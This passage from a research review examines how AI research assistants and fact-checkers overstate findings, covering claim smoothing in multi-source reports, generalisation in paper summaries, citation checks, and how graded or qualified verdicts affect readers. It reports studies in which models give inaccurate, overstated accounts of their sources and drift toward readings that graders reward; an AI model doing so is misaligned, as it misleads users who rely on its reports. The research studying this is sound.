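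They would then train two copies of the same model on the same requests. For the first copy, the grader would accept every right answer based on the average of daily prices, but only half of those based on the other calculation. For the second copy, it would do the reverse. Wrong answers would earn nothing from either grader. Finally, both copies would answer new ambiguous requests, with no mention of a grader, and the researchers would calculate:

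effect of grading = share of the first copy's answers that average the daily prices − share of the second copy's answers that do

If the shares were 70% and 40%, the effect would be 30 percentage points. The wording, difficulty and usual conventions would be the same for both copies, so they couldn't explain the gap. Training each copy several times would show how much of the gap was due to chance. The researchers should also count how often each copy mentions the other calculation, because a model might learn to prefer one reading and still tell the user about both.

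A similar experiment could test whether models favour the reading that is easiest to answer. The grader would treat both calculations alike. For half of the requests, the researchers would make one calculation harder, for example by storing the rental durations in a separate table that the model has to find. For the other half, they would make the other calculation harder. If models consistently switched to whichever calculation was easier, that would be much better evidence than the 50 misread Erdős problems, because the experiment would count every attempt, not just the correct ones.

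## Do research assistants keep the limits of what their sources found?

A research assistant can turn a true narrow finding into a false broad claim. Suppose a tenant asks about recording calls in Illinois, and the assistant finds the current statute, which forbids secretly recording a private conversation without everyone's consent (r1). The assistant writes, "Illinois law forbids recording a conversation without everyone's consent," and cites the statute. This broader claim (r2) is false. A checker that follows the citation will find a passage about the crime of recording without consent, and may well approve the claim.

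Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, study this error in long reports that draw on many documents, and call it smoothing. A claim is smoothed if it meets three conditions:

- It is a conclusion based on several pieces of evidence.
- Some of the evidence supports at least part of it.
- As a whole, it is stronger or broader than the evidence warrants.

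They describe three common patterns. In scope expansion, the report drops the conditions under which a result held. In unsupported composition, it combines findings that nobody has tested together. One report listed three techniques that can each make a model cheaper to run, and concluded that using all three would keep even a very large model fast. In premature closure, the wording is too final. For example, one report included the claim that a technique "fundamentally resolves" a problem that it only reduces.

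### Searching for support and for qualifications

Their method, SmoothScore, has four main steps:

1. A language model extracts the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, and keeps any hedges and limits stated with them.
2. For each conclusion, a support agent reads every document the report cites and collects quotations in favour. A skeptic agent searches the same documents for quotations that contradict, limit or qualify it.
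3. The model groups the quotations by topic, such as cost or accuracy, so that evidence on the same point can be compared.
4. A judge model, GPT-5, scores the conclusion from 1 to 5 according to the smallest change that would make it faithful to the quotations.

The table shows roughly how the scale would apply to an assistant that had read the Illinois statute, including its exemptions.

| Score | Change needed | What the assistant might write |
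|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Secretly recording a private conversation without everyone's consent is generally illegal. |
| 2 | Add a caveat | Secretly recording a private conversation without everyone's consent is illegal. |
| 3 | Revise the scope, certainty or comparison | Recording a conversation without everyone's consent is illegal. |
| 4 | Recast the conclusion as much narrower or mixed | Recording a conversation is illegal. |
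| 5 | Replace the conclusion | Recording a conversation is illegal even if everyone consents. |

One test question was whether reinforcement learning would become the mainstream way to improve reasoning models. A report concluded that it "will become a mainstream component of reasoning-model training", especially where answers can be checked automatically. The support agent found 61 relevant quotations, including one reporting that reinforcement learning had raised a model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. The skeptic agent found 77 quotations, including one about a strong reasoning model trained on only 1,000 examples by a simpler method. Supporting quotations were in the majority on only one topic, gains on tasks with objective answers (31 to 9).

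Counting quotations would have weighed against the conclusion, but GPT-5 was instructed not to count them. It considered what the conclusion claimed, and "a mainstream component" allows for other methods. It gave a score of 2 and asked for a caveat that the approach depends on a reliable way to check answers.

### Results for seven systems

Singha Roy and colleagues tested seven systems on 125 questions from four collections. They count a score of 3 or more as material smoothing and 4 or more as severe. The table shows each system's lowest and highest rates across the four collections.

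| System | Conclusions scoring 3 or more | Conclusions scoring 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 25–27% | 1–3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with web search | 23–32% | 2–4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 45–54% | 3–8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | 46–60% | 5–9% |
| DR Tulu, an open research agent | 59–68% | 7–13% |
| QUEST, an open research agent | 55–73% | 12–23% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% | 22–35% |

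Gemini also wrote the longest reports, but length doesn't explain much, because each system's longer reports were only slightly more smoothed than its shorter ones. The type of question also seemed to matter. When asked which of two approaches was more promising, systems tended to pick one and drop the qualifications that made the choice difficult.

To check the scores, two of the researchers independently rated 73 conclusions from Luna, DR Tulu and Gemini without knowing which system wrote each one. They gave the same score 58% of the time and were within one point 96% of the time. GPT-5 agreed with the first researcher almost as often, at 56% and 93%. But when GPT-5 gave a score of 3 or more, the first researcher did too only 62% of the time, so some of the rates in the table are probably too high. GPT-5 also exaggerated the gap between systems, giving Gemini an average of 3.04 and Luna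 1.71, compared with the researcher's 2.71 and 1.96. Two other judge models were harsher than GPT-5 but ranked the three systems in the same order, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages.

### Scope, certainty and cause

SmoothScore gives one number for several kinds of overstatement. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, counted them separately. Fourteen models answered 222 clinical questions using four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and had to support each claim with an exact quotation. A judge model then compared 7,049 claims with their quotations. It found that the quotations fully supported 55% of the claims, and it sorted the shortfalls in nearly all the rest into four types:

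| Shortfall | Example | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Widened scope | The quotation is about patients with diabetes, and the claim is about all patients. | 1.6% |
| Raised certainty | The quotation has "may consider", and the claim has "should". | 4.2% |
| Upgraded causation | The quotation reports an association, and the claim states a cause. | 0.2% |
| Added detail | The claim includes a point that the quotation doesn't mention. | 38.7% |

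Two other judge models found widened scope in 1.0% and 2.4% of claims, and raised certainty in 3.1% and 2.8%.

Most of the added details came from the guidelines. One model wrote that a patient should hear about taking low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy, but the passage it quoted didn't mention when to start. For 94% of the partly supported claims with an added detail, a search of the sections the model had read found text that supported the detail. These claims mainly needed better quotations rather than narrower wording.

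These rates of overstatement are far below SmoothScore's, partly because the tasks were different. The clinical answers were two or three sentences long and based on a few passages that the researchers supplied, and every factual sentence counted. SmoothScore covers only a report's main conclusions, where a system has to combine evidence from many documents. Zhang and colleagues also count scope as widened only when the quotation itself states the narrower population. If a model quotes a recommendation but omits the next sentence, which limits it to patients over 65, a claim about all patients isn't counted. The true rate is therefore probably higher than 1.6%.

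### Summaries of a single paper

Summarising one paper should be easier than combining dozens, but models overstate there too. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three ways in which a summary can broaden a result:

- It replaces a quantified statement with a generic, such as "parental warmth is protective", which readers may take to cover nearly everyone.
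- It changes the past tense, which describes the people studied, to the present.
- It turns a finding into a recommendation, for example from "patients benefited from the therapy" to "doctors should recommend the therapy".

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one conclusion of these kinds. When the researchers simply asked for a summary, the number rose to 40 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 65 with ChatGPT-4o and 89 with LLaMA 3.3. Asking for accuracy often increased the number. With a prompt that told the model to avoid inaccuracies, DeepSeek's number rose from 46 to 87, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. For full medical articles, the odds that a model's summary contained a broad conclusion were almost five times those for an expert's summary of the same article.

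Some of these changes wouldn't mislead readers. "The drug reduces pain" is broader than "the drug reduced pain", but many readers would draw the same conclusion from both. Peters and Chin-Yee checked only whether a summary went beyond the original, not whether the broader conclusion was justified.

In their tests, the six newer models tended to generalise more than the four older ones, but later models have since replaced all ten. The evidence on current models shows that the problem remains, but it comes from other tasks, so it can't show whether the rate has risen or fallen. By SmoothScore's measure, Claude Opus 5.5 overstated about half of its main conclusions. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked models whether anyone had already studied each of 40 research questions, which came from newly accepted papers that the models couldn't find in their searches.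 When models described an earlier paper as nearly answering one of these questions, they were wrong 34 times out of 43. When asked for a yes or no, GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied, but it said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. Across 22 models, this gap was usually larger in the more capable ones.

### When the source overstates its own results

An assistant can also repeat its source's overstatement. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that 52.5% of abstracts on evaluations of AI generalise from the model tested to AI as a whole. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), a language model usually interpreted a paper's main result as stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion. That study used only one model and a few journals, but its result is relevant to the many assistants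 that can access little more than an abstract because the full text is behind a paywall.

In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) developed a way to measure such exaggeration. They took 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 machine-learning papers and had eight language models find the relevant evidence in the body of each paper. The models then scored each claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated), both with and without the peer reviewers' comments. The comments raised the scores by 0.028 on average. Two people with doctoral-level expertise rated 30 of the claims, and their agreement with the models was 0.62, where 1 is perfect.

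The researchers then trained a small model to predict the scores and tested it on four versions of one claim, keeping the evidence the same. The paper had found that a language model's numerical representations of sentences moved towards a central point during training.

| Wording | Score |
|---|---|
| The movement is one of several processes that organise the representations. | 0.10 |
| The representations move towards the centre, and more areas are now better defined. | 0.20 |
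| The movement is consistent and clarifies under-represented areas. | 0.60 |
| We formally prove that training makes the representations converge at the centre. | 0.85 |

The last version scored highest because the paper contained experiments but no proof. This scale is more informative than a true-or-false label because all four versions relate to the evidence. But it compares a paper's claims only with the paper's own evidence, so a modest claim based on a badly designed experiment can still get a low score.

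### Why a supporting citation is not enough

Many citation checks give only a yes or no verdict on whether a source supports a claim. This misses smoothing for three reasons. A partly supported claim must be marked yes or no, and a lenient checker will mark it yes. The checker may read only the cited passage, while the qualification is elsewhere in the document or in another cited document. If the checker splits the claim into parts, each part may pass even though no source supports the combination, as with the three techniques for making models cheaper.

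Some checkers avoid part of this problem. HallDetect subtracts the strongest contradiction from the strongest support, so a passage saying that open recording is legal would count against r2. But many limits don't contradict the broader claim. If a trial included only adults, nothing in its report contradicts a claim about children.

Zyskind's results suggest that models can often detect the error when given the right question. In separate checks, the models graded how closely each paper answered the research question, using the full text where available. They rejected 31 of the 34 descriptions that had been wrong. On a larger set of constructed questions, they rejected 120 of 138 wrong descriptions and kept 230 of 245 correct ones. So a checker should assess how much the source establishes and what it leaves open, as well as whether it supports the claim.

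### What reduces the error

Assistants often cite documents they haven't opened. On the largest of the four collections, Luna opened 19% of the documents it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%, although Sonnet may have seen more of the text in its search results. Singha Roy and colleagues therefore had the two models rewrite their reports with the full text of those documents, instructions to respect the documents' limits, or both. The instructions were to state the conditions under which a result held, report disagreements, avoid combining findings into a stronger conclusion, and avoid language more conclusive than the evidence warranted.

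| What the model had | Luna: conclusions scoring 3 or more | Sonnet 5: conclusions scoring 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and the instructions | 26% | 44% |
| The full documents | 23% | 51% |
| The full documents and the instructions | 12% | 25% |

The documents and the instructions together worked much better than either alone. One report had advised that a model's protection of earlier learning should be "soft and probabilistic, not permanently frozen", although freezing had worked in some of its sources. With the documents and the instructions, the new report listed both approaches. SmoothScore may somewhat overstate the improvement, because the instructions describe almost exactly what it penalises.

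Opening more pages may not help if the assistant sees only the parts that match what it was looking for. On the same collection, QUEST visited 74% of the documents it cited and still heavily smoothed over their limits. Another model read each page for it and returned extracts chosen to fit QUEST's stated goal, and those extracts could easily leave out a limitation.

Zyskind replaced the model's free-form answer with a template that first states the model's separate judgement, then uses the paper checks to explain what the closest paper leaves unanswered. This raised Astra's rate of plainly reporting that a question was open from 8% to 95%. Telling models to begin with their judgement helped much less, raising the average for six systems from 52% to 63% when all of them had the same papers. The later paragraphs of these answers still made the question sound partly answered.

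Zhang and colleagues changed one instruction, asking for a quotation that supported every point in the claim instead of a short quotation. The share of quoted claims with full support rose by 11 percentage points on average. They don't report whether the models also overstated less, and longer quotations alone could explain much of the gain.

### Generalising without overstating

One could reply that a useful synthesis has to generalise. A report that repeats each study's exact sample and conditions leaves readers to do the synthesis themselves. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that people often want to know what a result means for them now, and that generalising is essential to science when the evidence warrants it.

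Chen, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Stateful Discovery*, provide some evidence for this reply. They gave AI agents 40 datasets and asked for discoveries, without specifying a question. A judge model scored each claim from 1 to 5 for how well the evidence supported it and, separately, for how much it added to a basic first analysis. The agent with the best-supported claims averaged 4.78 for support but 1.44 for value, because most of its claims were simple statistical summaries. Chen and colleagues' system averaged 3.76 for support and 3.09 for value. About a quarter of its claims scored at least 4 on both, compared with 5% of the other agent's. An assistant that aimed only to avoid overstatement could therefore end up saying very little.

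But the results suggest that checking claims only slightly lowers their value. With an added step that tested each claim against the evidence and competing explanations, average support rose from 3.18 to 3.63, while average value fell only from 3.23 to 3.11. The number of claims fell by about half, though a further step that managed what to investigate next brought most of them back.

SmoothScore doesn't penalise generalising as such either. Its rules let a conclusion leave out findings that wouldn't change it, and a few exceptions don't count against a claim that something "generally" works. An assistant can also go beyond its sources if it shows which part is its own inference. For example, the Illinois eavesdropping statute never mentions landlords or meetings, but an assistant could tell the tenant that the statute covers only secret recording, so openly recording a meeting with a landlord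 should not break it.

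## Do qualified verdicts serve readers better than one-word verdicts?

Once a checker has decided which reading to judge and what the evidence shows, it still has to word the verdict. For the claim "It is illegal in Illinois to record a conversation", a tenant might see any of these:

- A label: "Refuted."
- A rating on a graded scale: "Half True."
- An explanation that states the reading: "True of secretly recording a private conversation without everyone's consent. Recording openly does not break the eavesdropping law."

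A label is quick to read and easy to count and share. A rating also shows that the claim is partly right, but not which part. If the tenant reads the explanation, it gives them enough information to act on.

### PolitiFact's scale

The best-known graded scale is the Truth-O-Meter, which PolitiFact has used since 2007. Adair (2013), in *Principles of PolitiFact*, defines its six ratings roughly as follows:

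| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| True | Accurate, with nothing significant missing |
| Mostly True | Accurate, but needs clarification or more information |
| Half True | Partly accurate, but omits important details or takes things out of context |
| Mostly False | Contains some truth, but ignores critical facts that would change the impression |
| False | Inaccurate |
| Pants on Fire | Inaccurate and ridiculous |

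The Illinois claim fits both "Half True" and "Mostly False" because it is right about some recordings but leaves out the conditions. The rating depends on whether the editors regard those conditions as important details or critical facts. The names of the ratings matter too. PolitiFact explained early on that a statement could be "barely true without being false", but it now calls that rating "Mostly False".

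PolitiFact also has a rule for statements that make two or more factual assertions. Its staff look at each one and then rate the overall accuracy. In the statement "Illinois got a new eavesdropping law in 2014, and it forbids recording any conversation," the first part is true and the second is false. "Half True" would be a natural rating, but a reader who saw only the rating wouldn't know which part to believe.

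Uscinski and Butler's *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (2013) criticised fact-checkers for treating a statement that contains several facts as a single fact. It argued that this practice, like rating predictions as accurate or inaccurate, assumes that facts are unambiguous and not open to interpretation.

The criticism applies better to the published rating than to the discussion behind it. According to *The Principles of the Truth-O-Meter*, PolitiFact's later account of its methods, the reporter and three editors ask whether a statement is literally true, and also "Is there another way to read the statement?" They consider the speaker's evidence and PolitiFact's past ratings before the editors vote, and two votes decide the rating. But readers who see only "Half True" have to open the article to find out whether one of two assertions is false, every assertion is true but misleading, or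 the statement is true on only one reading.

### How far fact-checkers agree

Professional fact-checkers disagree mainly about ambiguous or partly true claims, as Staliūnaitė and Vlachos (2025) note in *DIS2DIS*, citing a 2018 comparison by Chloe Lim. Lim compared PolitiFact with the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker and found that both had checked only about one statement in ten. Among these, they agreed fairly well on obvious truths and outright falsehoods, but much less on statements in the "Half True" to "Mostly False" range.

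A 2023 comparison of PolitiFact with Snopes, another American fact-checking site, seems far more reassuring. Among 749 claims that both sites had checked, it found only one conflicting verdict after adjusting for minor differences in rating.

That adjustment explains much of the contrast. If one site rates a claim "False" and the other rates it "Mostly False", they disagree about the rating but not about whether to believe the claim. Lim's comparison counted differences in the middle of the scale, while the later one set the minor ones aside. The claims probably differed too, since Snopes checks many online rumours and hoaxes that are plainly false, whereas Lim studied statements by politicians. The two results are compatible because fact-checkers rarely contradict each other outright but often differ over how much credit a partly true claim deserves, which they have to decide when they use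 a graded scale. The problem isn't limited to politics, since AmbiFC's annotators and Joseph and colleagues' medical experts also disagreed.

Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the ratings were right. Michelle Amazeen, replying to Uscinski and Butler in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* (2015), took agreement between fact-checkers as a sign of accuracy. Uscinski answered in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)* (2015) that shared political biases could explain the agreement just as well. With an ambiguous claim, two checkers may also agree only because both chose the same reading without saying so.

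Ratings also change meaning when researchers combine them. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) merged the verdicts of many fact-checking organisations into five categories because the organisations don't share a rating scale. PolitiFact's "half-true" became "Partly False/Misleading". The change is defensible, since something half true is partly false, but a model trained on the merged labels would learn to describe such claims by what is wrong with them.

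### Five models using the same scale

AI models have the same trouble with the middle of a scale. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports a test in which five leading models with web search rated claims submitted by users to Lenz. The models chose from "True", "Mostly True", "Mixed", "Mostly False" and "False", each with a short definition. On 63% of the 997 claims, at least one model gave a different rating from the others.

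Lenz, which ran the study, operates a fact-checking service, so it has an interest in showing that people shouldn't rely on a single model. The study did not establish correct answers, so it measures disagreement rather than accuracy. Each model also rated each claim only once, so some of the disagreement may be chance variation that would also appear between two runs of the same model.

How often the models disagreed again depends on what counts as disagreement. For 40% of the claims, the models' two most distant ratings were one step apart, such as "True" and "Mostly True". For 23%, they were at least two steps apart. One model chose "True" and another chose "False" for only 3% of the claims.

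The next table covers the claims on which at least three models agreed, and shows how often all five did.

| Majority rating | Claims | All five agreed |
|---|---|---|
| True | 502 | 54% |
| Mostly True | 129 | 5% |
| Mixed | 30 | 7% |
| Mostly False | 76 | 11% |
| False | 148 | 51% |

Part of this pattern comes from the scale. A model that leans slightly one way or the other can move a "Mostly True" rating up or down, but it can only move a "True" rating down. The models also used the labels differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated 60% of the claims "True" and 7% "Mostly True", while Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research rated 32% "True" and 28% "Mostly True". The combined shares are much closer, at 67% and 60%. So much of the disagreement seems to be about when a caveat deserves a lower rating, and a user who sees "Mostly True" learns little about the caveat.

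Replacing the scale with "true" and "false" would hide this disagreement without settling it. Ratings now split between "True" and "Mostly True" would look unanimous, and the caveat implied by "Mostly True" would disappear.

Lenz had also reworded the claims to remove ambiguous phrasing and emotional language before the models rated them, so the 63% may understate how much models disagree about claims as people type them. Even after the rewording, at least one claim was still ambiguous: "Chickens existed before chicken eggs existed." This is true if a chicken egg is an egg laid by a chicken, and false if it is an egg with a chicken inside. Grok 4.5 rated it "True", Gemini "False", Sonar "Mostly False", and Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "Mixed".

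*Beyond Benchmarks* argues that because only one rating can be the most correct, disagreement between models sets a minimum for how often they are wrong. This holds for a claim with one meaning, but not for the chicken claim, where "True" and "False" could each be correct on the reading a model used. The study acknowledges that some nuanced claims may fit more than one category, but counting the errors would first require a record of which reading each model judged.

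The models' confidence scores helped somewhat to identify contested claims. The models scored 76% of their answers 9 or 10 out of 10, so one model's high confidence means little. But when all five models scored their confidence at 9 or above, their ratings were two or more steps apart on only 3% of claims, compared with 54% when at least one model's confidence was 6 or below. A service that runs several models could treat a single low score as a reason to look for a second reading or missing evidence.

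Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes another test, in which 15 models had to predict which of six ratings PolitiFact had given to more than 6,000 claims. Using only their training, the models reached macro-F1 scores of about 0.1 to 0.3. With summaries of PolitiFact's articles, the best reached 0.90. The researchers conclude that models mainly lack the right information. That is probably part of the explanation, but PolitiFact's articles also contain its reasoning about how serious an omission is. A model could have every fact about a claim and still fail to predict whether three editors had rated it "Half True" or "Mostly False".

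### Rewriting the claim instead of rating it

Staliūnaitė and Vlachos propose replacing the label on an ambiguous claim with a more precise version of the claim, one that the evidence fully supports. One claim in their dataset is that the king of Cambodia has power. According to the evidence, the constitution gives the king no political power, but Norodom Sihanouk had great influence because people revered him. The rewritten claim, that the king has no political power but has had influence, shows readers both what is true and why someone might have disputed the original.

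The dataset consists mostly of AmbiFC claims that had divided annotators. One person labelled a claim and rewrote it, and the next person judged the new version as if it were an original claim. This continued until someone judged a version to be supported as it stood. If three rewrites didn't achieve that, the final version became "It is not clear from the evidence whether…", followed by the claim. One rewrite was enough for only about half of the claims. The dataset has 1,501 items, each with a claim, the evidence and a final version.

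As an entry test, annotators had to correct the claim that gold is the highest award an album can get. The evidence goes on to describe platinum, multi-platinum and finally diamond, but 15% of the corrections named platinum as the highest and another 6% named multi-platinum. Staliūnaitė and Vlachos suggest that people stopped reading once they had enough to reject the claim. Stopping there is safe for a checker that only has to return "refuted", but one that has to state what is true needs to read the rest of the evidence.

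They then trained a small model on the dataset and asked crowdworkers whether its rewrites, and those of others, were good. The ratings cover 50 claims.

| Who rewrote the claim | All claims | Ambiguous claims |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (claim left unchanged) | 27% | 10% |
| Llama 3, a larger model given eight examples | 67% | 60% |
| The trained model | 72% | 74% |
| People | 82% | 85% |

The people did significantly better than either model, but the difference between the two models could be due to chance. Both models are far behind current ones, so the table is weak evidence of what AI can do now. The human result is more informative, since nearly a fifth of the final versions that people had worked on still did not satisfy the raters.

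Automatic scoring could not replace the raters. A common measure of how closely a text matches a reference gave the unchanged claims 94.1 out of 100 and the trained model's rewrites 93.1, because a good rewrite often adds only a few words.

Some of the successes are also doubtful. For the claim that you can name your child anything in America, the model wrote, "You can name your kid anything in America, but restrictions exist." Staliūnaitė and Vlachos consider this suitable, but the second half contradicts the first. The human version is much better because it limits the claim to Kentucky, which has no naming laws, and mentions that other states restrict length or obscenity.

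A rewrite can also correct a claim in a way that readers miss. For the Illinois claim, the method might produce "It is illegal in Illinois to secretly record a private conversation without everyone's consent." Every word is needed, but someone who believed that all recording without consent was illegal might read it as confirmation. Adding that open recording is allowed would prevent this. The dataset's raters judged whether rewrites were good, but nobody tested what readers believed after reading them.

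### What readers do with AI verdicts

An early experiment on readers found that an AI fact-checker could be accurate about falsehoods and still not help. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants also saw a fact-check from ChatGPT, some could choose to see one, some saw a fact-check by people, and the rest saw none. Those asked about belief said whether they thought each headline was accurate. The researchers then calculated:

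discernment = share of true headlines believed − share of false headlines believed

Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 percentage points, mostly because people believed more of the true headlines. Seeing ChatGPT's fact-checks lowered discernment by 4.5 points, which could be due to chance, and having the option to see them had almost no effect.

ChatGPT's answers were part of the reason. It correctly called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. But it confirmed only three of the true headlines, called four of them false, and was unsure about 13. These figures are out of date, because the researchers first posted the study in 2023 and used GPT-3.5, which had no information about recent events. The readers' reactions may be less dated. Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT called false fell by about 13 points, and belief in the two false headlines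 it was unsure about rose by about 9.

That last result is a reason to be wary of hedges like ChatGPT's unsure answers, which often began by saying that the event was possible and then said that ChatGPT had no information about it. Some readers may have taken "possible" as mild support. A verdict such as "true of secret recordings but not of open ones" gives readers something to reason with, but these hedges don't. The evidence is thin, though, because the effect rests on two headlines and the experiment wasn't designed to compare ways of wording a verdict. The human and AI fact-checks also differed in accuracy and style, and only the AI ones were labeled with their source.

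Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, varied the explanation while keeping the verdict the same. They showed 208 people eight claims each, with an AI system's verdict of true or false and its percentage certainty. One group also got an explanation of the verdict, another got an explanation of why the system was more or less certain, and a third got neither. Everyone could open two documents the system had used, and then chose whether to use its verdict or do more research.

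| | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of the uncertainty | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was correct | 76% | 71% | 73% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 39% | 32% | 36% |
| Opened every document | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The differences in the first two rows could be due to chance. People in all three groups were much more likely to accept correct verdicts than wrong ones, and they reported using the documents in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. Those without an explanation seem to have compensated by reading more. The experiment therefore shows only that explanations added little for people who had the evidence beside them and up to five minutes per claim. In earlier studies that linked to outside sources, people followed the links only 10% to 28% of the time, and such readers may depend much more on the wording of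 the verdict.

One of the claims was that a windmill "could spin until it falls apart" without generating the energy that went into building it. The evidence supports this if it means that some windmills might never generate that much energy, since a badly placed one may not, but the claim is false if it means that windmills in general never do. The system's verdict, "False" with 31% certainty, didn't show which reading was being rejected. The explanation mentioned both good and bad sites and made clear that the system was rejecting the claim about all windmills. People who saw no explanation had to work that out from the documents. But Warren and colleagues measured whether people relied on the system, not what they came to believe about windmills.

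The researchers had also replaced claims that people found too vague in a trial run. One person said the system "should just throw out" such a claim. Replacing them made sense for an experiment about trust in AI, but it removed some of the claims for which a qualified verdict would matter most.

### Testing verdicts that name their reading

Neither of these experiments varied whether the verdict named the reading it applied to, so they leave the main question unmeasured. A direct test could show people the Illinois claim with one of the three verdicts at the start of this section, and then ask whether the eavesdropping law allows someone to:

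- secretly record a private phone call without the other person's consent
- put a phone on the table at a meeting and openly record it
- record a conversation when everyone has agreed

People who saw "Refuted" might conclude that all three recordings are allowed, when the first is illegal. People who saw "Half True" would know that some recordings are illegal but would have to guess which. The explanation answers all three questions, although it only implies the last answer, so people who read it should do much better than those who saw only a verdict.

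Many people won't read it, and the test should allow for that by letting them skim as they would online. Suppose every verdict starts with a label and the explanation comes underneath. Let r be the share of people who read the explanation, a the share of those who then answer correctly, and b the share who answer correctly from the label alone:

share who answer correctly = r × a + (1 − r) × b

Suppose 90% of people who read the explanation understand the verdict, compared with 50% of those who read only the label. Overall, 60% understand it if a quarter of people read the explanation, and 76% do if 65% read it. A better explanation helps only the people who read it, so when few do, changing the label could help more. A five-word label such as "True of secret recordings only" would probably raise the 50% figure.

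The test should also include claims that are false on every reasonable reading. Qualified verdicts might make readers more lenient towards those too, for instance if people came to see "false, if it means…" as an invitation to look for a true reading. An experiment with only ambiguous claims would measure the benefit of naming the reading but not this harm.
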